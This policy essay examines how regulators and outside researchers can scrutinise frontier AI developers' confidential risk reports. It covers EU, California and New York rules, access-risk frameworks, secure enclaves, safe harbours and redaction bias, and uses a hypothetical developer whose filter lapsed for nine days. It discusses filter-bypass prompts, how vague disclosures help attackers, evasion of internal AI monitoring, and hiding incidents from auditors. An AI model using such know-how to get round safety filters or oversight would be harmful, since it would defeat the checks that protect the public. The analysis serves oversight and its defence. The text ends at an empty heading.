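The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model. The developer must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but only if the Office asks for it. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

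The Act contains little detail on what makes a good risk report, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

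The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires two main documents. A framework sets out how the company will assess and limit risk in general, and a model report applies that framework to one model. The AI Office must receive the model report by the day the company releases the model in the EU, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The company must give the Office both documents unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. It does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

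For each relevant test, a model report must include at least five randomly chosen prompts with the model's answers, and the Office can ask for more. If 2% of Wren's answers to Larkfield's 1,200 laboratory questions were alarming, a random sample of only five would include no alarming answers about 90% of the time.

The company must also have qualified outsiders test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already passed its risk assessment. The second is for a company that searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. The second exception makes sense while so few people can do the work, but a company could also qualify for it by offering terms that good evaluators won't accept. A company that uses either exception must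 justify doing so in the model report, so the AI Office can at least object.

Outside evaluators who need to see confidential information must agree to protect it. The company includes their reports in its own as far as confidentiality terms allow. Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access to the model after release, and not to retaliate against those who publish findings responsibly. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These promises concern the model, so they don't help a researcher who wants Larkfield's incident log.

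Officials and everyone else who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

An academic can sometimes get past this barrier by joining the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand documents from its developer. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. But experts in both roles help answer the Commission's questions and must keep what they read confidential, so they are more like temporary officials than independent researchers.

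Everyone else gets only a summary of the framework and the model report, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and the Code does not require it to show where it has done so. A researcher could ask the Commission for the full report under the EU's general law on access to documents, but her request would probably fail. The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

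### California's SB 53

California relies more on publication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved.

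California's SB 53 sets no standard for developers' safety documents. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators just before the final vote.

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the removed text for five years.

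The five-year rule would require Larkfield to keep the half page it blacked out, but nobody has to read it. The Attorney General, the only one who can seek the law's fines, could presumably demand the half page in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect Larkfield.

A bigger weakness, which METR's reviews of redactions share, is that the rules cover only text that a company wrote and then removed. A transparency report consists of summaries, so Larkfield could leave out the nine days without a filter. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

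Larkfield would probably not have to report the nine days as an incident either. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most of the definition covers only events in which someone has already been hurt, and nobody was hurt while Larkfield's filter was off. If Larkfield's framework had promised a working filter for every customer, failing to keep that promise would have broken the law, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

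Even then, the state would have to find out. An employee who manages such risks could tell the Attorney General, and Larkfield could not punish her for doing so or use a contract to stop her. SB 53 does not give her the same protection if she tells a researcher.

California's law covers models that a company uses only internally better than the EU's rules, which mostly exclude them. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

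An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. The committee explains that legislators dropped that requirement to satisfy opponents and also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the bill's main duties.

The law's stated reason for keeping these reports confidential is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to redact some passages, but it does not explain why the harmless ones should stay secret.

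*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, so companies should design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence while government checks their claims. It adds that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI and make sure that officials learn enough about serious incidents. So far the state has relied on companies' disclosures much more than it has checked them, and SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a developer's records.

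California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 7 December 2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, though she thought its broad duties lacked enough detail. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports much like California's, probably with similar room for redaction.

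The amendments to New York's RAISE Act weakened one useful provision. The original act would have given the Attorney General access to a company's unredacted safety protocol, but under the final version companies report to the state's financial regulator, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

That regulator, the Department of Financial Services, already supervises banks and insurers. It has broad power to make rules under the act and will set up an office to carry out the act. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and help fund it, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Depending on the department's rules, New York officials could therefore see much more than California's do. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

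Illinois has a law of its own, which also deals with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

If Larkfield were large enough for all these laws to apply and had signed the EU's Code, it would share its risk report on Wren roughly as follows. Its disclosures in New York should resemble those in California until New York's regulator asks for more.

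| Part of Larkfield's report | EU's AI Office | California's officials | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | All of it, by launch day | Whatever Larkfield publishes | A summary |
| Test results | Results and a few random transcripts, with more on request | Whatever Larkfield publishes | A summary |
| Prompts that beat the filter | On request | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training record | On request | Nothing | A summary of the training data, under the EU Act |
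| Incident log | On request, with prompt reports of serious harm | Prompt reports, mostly of deaths and injuries | Very little |
| Outside audit | Included if confidentiality terms allow | Whatever Larkfield publishes | How far outsiders were involved |

The AI Office could read nearly everything if it asked the right questions. Larkfield might even have to disclose the nine days without a filter unprompted, because the Code requires an updated model report when something materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable. But Larkfield would be the first to judge whether the nine days had done so.

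### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both rely on private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers. MONITOR would also require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards.

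The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, argued that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

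On paper, these evaluators would have a much stronger position than METR's team at Anthropic, because a company could not end their access when it disliked their questions. They would also see models that are never released to the public, which EU officials mostly do not see. But they would work for the government, and their access alone would not let anyone outside the government see the evidence.

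The plan is also slow, since most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, so it would publish three to six reports before the evaluators started work. The White House wants outside checks much sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

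Supporters of private verification argue that verifiers can adapt faster than legislation. When the first version of FRONTIER appeared, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, said that a competitive market of verifiers would work better than trying to write perfect rules, according to Capitol Releases. But if developers choose their own verifiers, competition could also push verifiers towards leniency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

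### Should only regulators read the documents?

All these schemes send the most sensitive material to officials or to assessors working under the law. A developer could reasonably argue that this is enough and that independent researchers should make do with the published summaries.

One argument for limiting access to officials is the risk of leaks. If five officials read Larkfield's list of prompts that get past the filter, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5%. If 50 equally careful researchers read it too, the chance rises to about 42%. These figures are invented, but more readers mean more risk, and a government can prosecute an official more easily than a foreign academic.

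This is a good reason to keep the prompts from most people, but a weak reason to withhold the nine days, since a leak of that fact would mainly hurt Larkfield. Governments also lose control of documents. For example, the Commission's confidential decision on X became public through a US congressional committee.

Regulators' legal powers are a stronger argument for relying on them. METR had no system records to compare with what Anthropic told it, but the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer that supplies misleading information. If Larkfield removed the nine days from its incident log, a visiting researcher would probably never know, whereas a regulator could ask for the filter's own records and force Larkfield to fix the problem.

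But these powers only help if someone uses them well. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a rule requiring models to pass a government assessment before release can be enforced only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. Several US statistical agencies stopped reviewing researchers' applications in 2025 because they were short of staff, and interpreting a risk report is probably harder than reviewing an application. Governments can hire or borrow experts, as the EU does with its scientific panel, and charge developers for the cost, as New York plans to. This would help a lot with funding, but a small office would still overlook some questions.

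Regulators may also grow too close to the companies, which is Gyges's complaint about METR. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. Politicians can also press a regulator to be lenient with an industry they favour.

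Legislatures and courts can watch the regulators only if they learn enough to notice a problem. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send legislators an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. A legislator who reads that there were three incidents cannot tell whether the Office investigated them thoroughly or merely filed the reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group, joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in telling the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do. That is slightly overstated, given how much some developers publish, but it is fair about the evidence they withhold.

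On balance, regulators should receive the full documents, since nobody else can force a developer to produce them or punish it for lying. But that does not mean they should be the only readers. METR's reviewers needed skill and patience, but no legal powers, to find the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey. Officials might have missed those flaws, and a second group of readers would add little to their work. A regulator that already holds a developer's documents could let approved researchers read them under strict conditions, but the EU, California and New York do not require it to.

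## Plans for giving third parties secure access to AI developers

A regulator or developer that lets more people read the developer's documents needs a plan to stop the secrets in them from leaking. Two groups published such plans in 2026. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, started from the risks of giving outsiders access to a company, while Brundage and colleagues started from how much an auditor must see for her findings to be credible. At least five people contributed to both plans, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were independent.

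### The RUSI taskforce

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the taskforce's results. The taskforce held three online workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff from leading AI companies. Google supported the project, and evaluators test Google's models. The paper argues against blanket restrictions, so its conclusions don't obviously favour Google. But the taskforce rated only the risks of giving evaluators access, not the downsides of denying it.

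It sorted the risks into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the company built the model to make a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model so that it behaves differently.
- Safety bypass: someone gets round the model's safeguards.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive information gets out by mistake.
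- Credential compromise: someone uses an evaluator's login or key.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

The taskforce treats weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the others.

Most of its examples do not involve outside evaluators. One exception is Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network soon after the company gave it to approved outside researchers in early 2023. In the example of stolen know-how, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with taking trade secrets. These cases justify some worry about outsiders and at least as much about staff.

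The taskforce then drew up a matrix that rates each type of access against each risk. The matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data, whereas the taskforce counts six types of access in its summary and seven in the main text. A rating is high if the risk would be much harder to bring about without that access, medium if the access helps significantly, and low if it helps only indirectly. The ratings are the experts' judgements, and the taskforce calls them indicative.

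The row closest to Larkfield's appendices is "Evaluation Data and Results":

| Risk | Rating | The taskforce's concern | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | High | Sensitive findings and methods get out | A secure place to handle the material, security training, a duty to report incidents |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | Results show what the model can do and where development is heading | Access only for people who need it, contract terms against competing use |
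| Safety bypass | Medium | Results show known weaknesses and defences | Time limits, agreed rules for disclosing findings |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Someone gets into the evaluation systems | Strong login checks, few permissions, a check of the evaluator's own security |
| Model manipulation | Low | The same as for capability reconstruction | None listed separately |
| Weaponisation | Low | A developer's analysis of threats helps an attacker choose a target | Vetting of evaluators |
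| Model theft and access persistence | Not applicable | | |

If a researcher asks to read Appendix A, which holds Wren's test results, the main risk is accidental exposure. Under the taskforce's plan, Larkfield would provide a secure environment for reading it. Larkfield and the researcher would share responsibility for her training, and their contract would require prompt notice if anything leaked.

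Under the taskforce's definition, almost any confidential document would score high for accidental exposure, because people can only leak what they have seen. The high rating is therefore less alarming than it looks, and it doesn't indicate how often evaluators leak. Overall, the taskforce ranks evaluation data as one of the two least risky types of access, along with putting questions to the model, which companies let paying customers do. If that ranking is right, developers have little reason to guard their test results as closely as their model weights.

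The taskforce lists three sets of controls (technical, procedural and contractual) for each of seven risks. It makes the developer solely responsible for eight of the 21 sets, and the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible for the other 13. The evaluator is never solely responsible, although the summary suggests that she sometimes would be. This arrangement helps small research groups, which can't afford to build secure systems, but it also means that the developer controls the setting in which the evaluator checks its claims.

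The taskforce considers the ability to alter a model the riskiest kind of access, but lists no separate controls for it. The matrix also has no row for incident logs, minutes of meetings or interviews with staff. Larkfield's Appendix D, which covers nine days without a filter and contains extracts from users' chats, therefore has no obvious place in it. The seven risks don't include users' privacy either.

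### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues include company records of this kind in their plan. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions. Each level adds to the access at the level below. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and their dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Cost | Feasible |
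|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months, several versions of the model to question, a few internal documents, the company's written statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, a partial view of the model's workings, full safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, full access to models and training data, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
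| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The last two dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

An auditor's chance of finding out about Larkfield's nine days depends on the level. At AAL-1 she relies mostly on what Larkfield tells her, so she would probably hear about them only if Larkfield mentioned them. At AAL-2 she can compare records of past incidents with what staff tell her. She would probably notice if Larkfield had left the nine days out of a summary, but not if it had deleted them from the log and everyone kept quiet. At AAL-3 she would have had her own monitoring in place in March and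 could have seen that the filter was off. AAL-4 is for a company that might tamper with the monitoring too. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need this level to check an agreement between the US and China.

The forecast for AAL-2 may have been a little optimistic. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in length and in the records METR saw, but METR didn't test the unreleased models, and Anthropic dropped one of the planned checks.

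The levels are also designed for auditors, and few academics have $300,000 to spend on one study. Brundage and colleagues suggest training professors and graduate students to work on audits alongside their research. More researchers would then read the documents, but they would be answering the lead auditor's questions instead of their own.

### Handling sensitive text

Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies do something similar before a merger. If one supermarket chain wants to buy another, a few of its employees may study the other chain's prices in a closed data room. The buyer then keeps those employees away from its own pricing decisions, in case the deal falls through.

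Larkfield could let two of the six auditors read Appendix B, which lists the prompts that got past Wren's filter. They could confirm the success rates without repeating the prompts to anyone. But the other four couldn't challenge their interpretation, so one reader would be too few.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". METR's team has since worked in Anthropic's offices, so on-site evaluation is now feasible, at least where the developer agrees.

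Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise or paraphrase a document without its sensitive details. A good summary of Larkfield's incident log might read "For nine days in March, a filter did not run for one customer" and leave out the users' chats. But the AI could also summarise the same log as "Safeguards ran all year with brief interruptions", and a researcher who hasn't seen the log can't tell which kind of summary she has. Larkfield can also steer the result if it chooses the AI model and writes the instructions.

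Someone allowed to read the original would therefore have to check at least a sample of the summaries against it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to pilot such methods, and want research into proving mathematically that the software handles sensitive documents correctly.

The audit report would come in several versions. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. If the auditor and the company disagreed about a redaction, an arbitrator or a standards body would decide.

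The arbitrator would be a clear improvement on METR's terms at Anthropic, which let the company redact without METR's consent. Brundage and colleagues also want other auditors with the full report and the same access to be able to repeat the key steps. That would have helped with METR's November assessment, because nobody else can check the redacted evidence.

### Getting answers without reading the data

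Researchers can answer some questions without reading anything confidential. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes PySyft, a remote-query tool that lets a researcher analyse data she can't see. The data holder gives her made-up data with the same layout as the real data, and she uses it to write her program. The data holder then reads the program and, if it approves, runs it on the real data and sends back only the answer.

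*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial at Dailymotion, a French video site. Outside researchers used a privacy-enhancing tool to test whether the site's algorithm favored highly suggestive videos, and found that it did not. They never saw the underlying data, so neither side needed a long legal review. EleutherAI, a research group, has tried the same tool on a language model's unpublished training data, which is closer to Larkfield's Appendix C.

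The weakness is that Dailymotion had to approve the question. According to Beers and Toner, in every deployment up to early 2025, the data holder could refuse any question.

A remote query keeps the company's data from the researcher, but she may have secrets too. An evaluator who tests a model on confidential questions doesn't want the developer to see them, because the developer might then train the model on them, even by accident. The developer, for its part, doesn't want to hand her the model. A hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides data and code from the machine's owner, lets them run the test anyway. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process, which in simplified form goes like this:

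1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip.
2. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the owner of the machine sees only scrambled data.
3. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
4. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in her questions, both encrypted.
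5. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed result and shuts down.

Both sides still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the company that runs the computers won't work together to break the protection.

Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute tested a secure enclave for AI evaluation in 2024, using public material in place of secrets. The model was GPT-2, an old one that anyone can download, and the data was five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of that.

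In the first trial with real secrets on both sides, held in 2026, Google provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and by then fairly old model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied its own confidential questions, and AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, supplied unused questions from a private benchmark. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions or answers. Writing for Google, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) argue in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that this makes test scores easier to trust.

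The protection was incomplete. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that the evaluators could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. The test also ran on Google's cloud, and a Google service verified the chip's signature, so the evaluators still had to place some trust in the company they were hiding their questions from. *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges these limits but gives no scores, so the trial is evidence that the method works on a real product, not that Gemini is safe. As in 2024, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

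Larkfield could use an enclave for much of Appendix A. A researcher who doubts the appendix's test results could run 200 questions of her own on Wren and leave with a single number.

The incident log is harder. A program could count the days the filter was off, but the researcher would first have to suspect that it had been off, and she would normally get that idea from reading the log. Larkfield could also refuse her question if it had to approve it. An enclave could show her the log, but then it would no longer keep the contents from her.

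An AI model inside the enclave might narrow the gap by answering open questions about the log, such as whether any safeguard had failed. Someone would still have to check each answer before it left the enclave, as staff at the US research data centers do with results.

An enclave also cannot verify that a document is true. It can prove which program ran, but if Larkfield loads a log with the nine days missing, the program will count zero days and the chip will sign the result. Beers and Toner hope that later systems will detect when developers delete records or swap one model for another.

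### Evaluators as targets

Third parties also have to protect the confidential information they hold. An evaluator who works with several developers may be a more attractive target for attackers than any one of those developers' smaller suppliers. METR (2026) has published details of its two security incidents, which involved ordinary mistakes.

In March, thieves stole the key from a server that a METR researcher ran outside METR's main systems. Over three weeks they used it to run up about $600,000 worth of usage on public AI models. The developer had given METR this usage for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it, and heavy usage was not unusual because METR was used to running very large experiments. The researcher had no access to sensitive material.

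In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to reach unreleased models. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. An independent security researcher reported a flaw in METR's systems that exposed a database of unpublished results, and METR paid a reward. The database was supposed to cover only models that weren't sensitive, but METR had put some sensitive output in it by mistake. METR found no evidence that the hackers had noticed the flaw.

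These incidents fit RUSI's categories well. The key theft was a credential compromise, and the database incident was an accidental exposure of evaluation data, the only risk the taskforce rated high in that row.

METR already had a security certification and internal barriers around sensitive data, and has since hired a head of security. Most university departments probably have weaker security. The RUSI taskforce wants developers to check an evaluator's security before granting access. This is reasonable if the evaluator takes files away, but it would exclude many small research groups.

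Developers can have researchers read safety documents on the developers' own computers, as METR does at Anthropic, so that universities hold no copies for a thief to steal.

### Safe harbours

METR paid the person who found its flaw, but another organisation might have threatened to sue. A legal safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a contract, that researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules won't be punished for their work.

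Researchers want this promise because safety tests can look like misuse. If a researcher asks Wren for help with a weapon to see whether the filter works, Larkfield's systems may close her account, and its terms of service may allow it to sue her. Brundage and colleagues argue that this prospect discourages useful research. Auditors also worry about being sued, because they are much smaller than the companies they examine. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue the auditor for far more than the auditor's fee.

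Brundage and colleagues want a safe harbour to cover both lawsuits and account bans. In return, researchers would have to test under published rules, report problems responsibly, and neither take nor misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this protection in their terms without waiting for a new law, as many companies already do for people who report security flaws.

The main danger is giving too much legal protection. If the law protected both an auditor who missed an obvious fault and the developer because it had passed the audit, a person harmed by the model might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore oppose blanket immunity. In a dispute, the researcher has to show that she followed the rules.

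That is fair, but it would not reassure everyone. A graduate student might follow every rule and still be unable to afford a year in court proving it. A quick ruling from a neutral body before she publishes would help her more than a good legal defence afterwards.

A safe harbour for people who read documents would also need different terms from one for people who test models. Suppose a researcher reads the incident log under a confidentiality agreement and wants to publish that the filter was off for nine days. Larkfield could call this a breach. To protect her, the safe harbour would have to distinguish facts that would help an attacker or a competitor from facts that would only embarrass Larkfield.

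Even then, it would protect only researchers who already had access. Beers and Toner therefore also want the law to support important projects that a developer would prefer to decline. They cite a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved.

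## What the cases share, where they differ, and one request worked through

The table compares five schemes that let, or promise to let, outsiders work on confidential material. UK Biobank is the example of the Five Safes framework because the inquiry into its leak produced the fullest record of the framework in use.

| | US research data centers | UK Biobank | Meta's partnerships | DSA, non-public data | METR inside Anthropic |
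|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits | The statistical agency | UK Biobank | Academic chairs, by agreement with Meta | A national regulator | Anthropic |
| Who decides on redactions | The agency's disclosure staff | Nobody checked files as they left | Meta, for confidential or personal information | The regulator, through terms set in advance | Anthropic |
| Where reading happens | A locked room, or sometimes remotely | Researchers' own computers, later an online platform | Meta's staff handled the raw data for the election study | Wherever the regulator specifies | Anthropic's offices and computers |
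| What may leave | Results and notes that staff have cleared | In practice, any file a user had made | Papers, after Meta's check | Findings, but not the data | Conclusions, and whatever evidence Anthropic does not cut |
| Penalties | Bans, fines, prison | Bans | Contract terms | Loss of access | Anthropic can end the access |
| Speed | Five or six months to the first record | Platform closed in April 2026 and still shut in October | Twenty months for the first full dataset | 80 working days on paper | Eleven weeks of work, published a week later |
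| Known leaks | No figures published | Records on GitHub and for sale | None reported | None, since nobody has had the data | None reported, though METR had two near misses earlier in 2026 |
| Known obstruction | Agencies paused reviews for lack of staff | None reported | Meta refused data on who follows whom | Platforms publish thin catalogues of their data | Anthropic dropped a planned check and cut most of the best evidence |

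The leaks in the table came from approved researchers or people using their logins, not from hackers. Most of the schemes have also been slow, usually because the data holder or regulator lacked the staff or the systems to run them. METR started quickly, but it was invited and did not have to apply.

The cases differ more in the kind of obstruction. US agencies that ran short of staff delayed harmless and awkward studies alike, whereas Meta and Anthropic had plenty of staff and turned down particular requests. A developer can also decline a whole evaluation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so when a leading British AI safety institute wanted to test its latest model.

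### Who gains from a redaction

The Census Bureau hides a pharmacist's income to protect the pharmacist, and its staff lose nothing if a study finds that nurses' pay has fallen. Larkfield's incident log, however, is about Larkfield itself. If Larkfield controls what leaves the room, it can influence what the public concludes, even if it never changes the researchers' conclusions.

Suppose a visiting team finds ten facts that bear on whether Wren is safe. Five are reassuring, five are worrying, and all ten would be somewhat useful to a competitor. Larkfield cuts one of the reassuring facts and four of the worrying ones, so readers see four reassuring facts and one worrying one. Every cut is accurately labeled, and a reviewer who considers the cuts one at a time might well approve them all. Someone can see the bias only by comparing what Larkfield cut with what it left in. METR judges redactions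 by their scope, justification, balance and materiality, but none of these criteria covers whether the cuts favor one conclusion.

Before publishing its August report, Anthropic had its model Claude compare the draft with internal records and look for omissions. According to The Next Web, Claude objected that Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. To its credit, Anthropic published the objection, but it did not publish the incident. Claude is Anthropic's own product and hardly an independent reviewer, so its objection suggests that the cut was too broad but doesn't settle the question, and readers can't check for themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so.

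The terms Anthropic announced in October look better. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the company as saying that it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment METR published in November, most of which METR had carried out before the announcement.

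Fixed categories reduce the company's discretion, but someone still has to decide whether a passage belongs in one. For example, the nine days without a filter affected only one customer, so Larkfield could classify the passage about them as customer data.

Larkfield's engineers know things an outsider doesn't, such as which line of the training record would save a rival six months of work and which would give the rival nothing new. Whoever rules on a redaction should therefore hear from the company first, but the company's knowledge is not a reason to let it make the ruling.

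### Why prose is harder to check than a table

Minimum counts suit tables, where the risk depends largely on how many people each figure counts. Green and Ritchie likewise limit their discussion of the Five Safes to research uses, such as statistical analysis, in the public sector.

Consider three sentences that a researcher might want to publish after reading Appendix B, which lists the prompts that testers used against Wren's filter:

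- The filter failed on 6% of the testers' prompts.
- The filter failed mostly on prompts in one particular language.
- The filter failed mostly on prompts in Welsh.

The sentence with the percentage gives an attacker almost no help, while the one about Welsh gives complete instructions. If Wren understands 90 languages, an attacker who reads the sentence about "one particular language" can try them all in an afternoon, even though the sentence looks vague. A minimum-count rule would not distinguish between these sentences. The checker has to judge how much work each one would save an attacker, which depends on how many possibilities remain and how quickly someone can try them. Only someone who knows how people attack models can judge this well.

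Sentences that are harmless separately can also reveal sensitive information together, much as two averages can reveal one nurse's pay. If one team reports that a single language caused the problem and another mentions that it was a Celtic language, an attacker has only a handful of languages to try. Somebody therefore has to keep a record of everything every team has published about the same documents.

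Even explaining a redaction can reveal too much. The note "we removed the name of a language" would give away most of the secret. In November, METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to leave out.

Researchers can often avoid the problem, because a conclusion about safety seldom depends on the dangerous detail. To argue that the filter is weak, a researcher needs the 6% but not the Welsh. Commercial secrets are harder to leave out. Anthropic removed estimates of how much its methods had improved, and those estimates were part of the evidence for METR's conclusion. A minimum-count rule would not help here either, because it protects individuals within a total and Anthropic wanted to hide the total.

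### Who is harmed by a leak, and for how long

If a user's chat about his illness leaks from Larkfield's incident log, he is harmed, and Larkfield can't make the information private again. A leaked prompt that defeats the filter could harm people with no connection to Larkfield, but Larkfield can often change the filter so that the prompt no longer works. If a leaked transcript contains useful instructions for making a weapon, changing Wren won't help, because a reader can follow the instructions without it.

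This suggests different rules for different passages. The weapon instructions should stay secret indefinitely, and so should the chat unless the user agrees to release it. Larkfield could publish the prompt once the filter reliably blocks it. A trade secret usually loses value as competitors catch up, so a redaction that made sense at first may protect very little within a year.

Evaluators can also report that a weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it. In March 2026, for example, METR announced that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

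### Checking a claim about weapons

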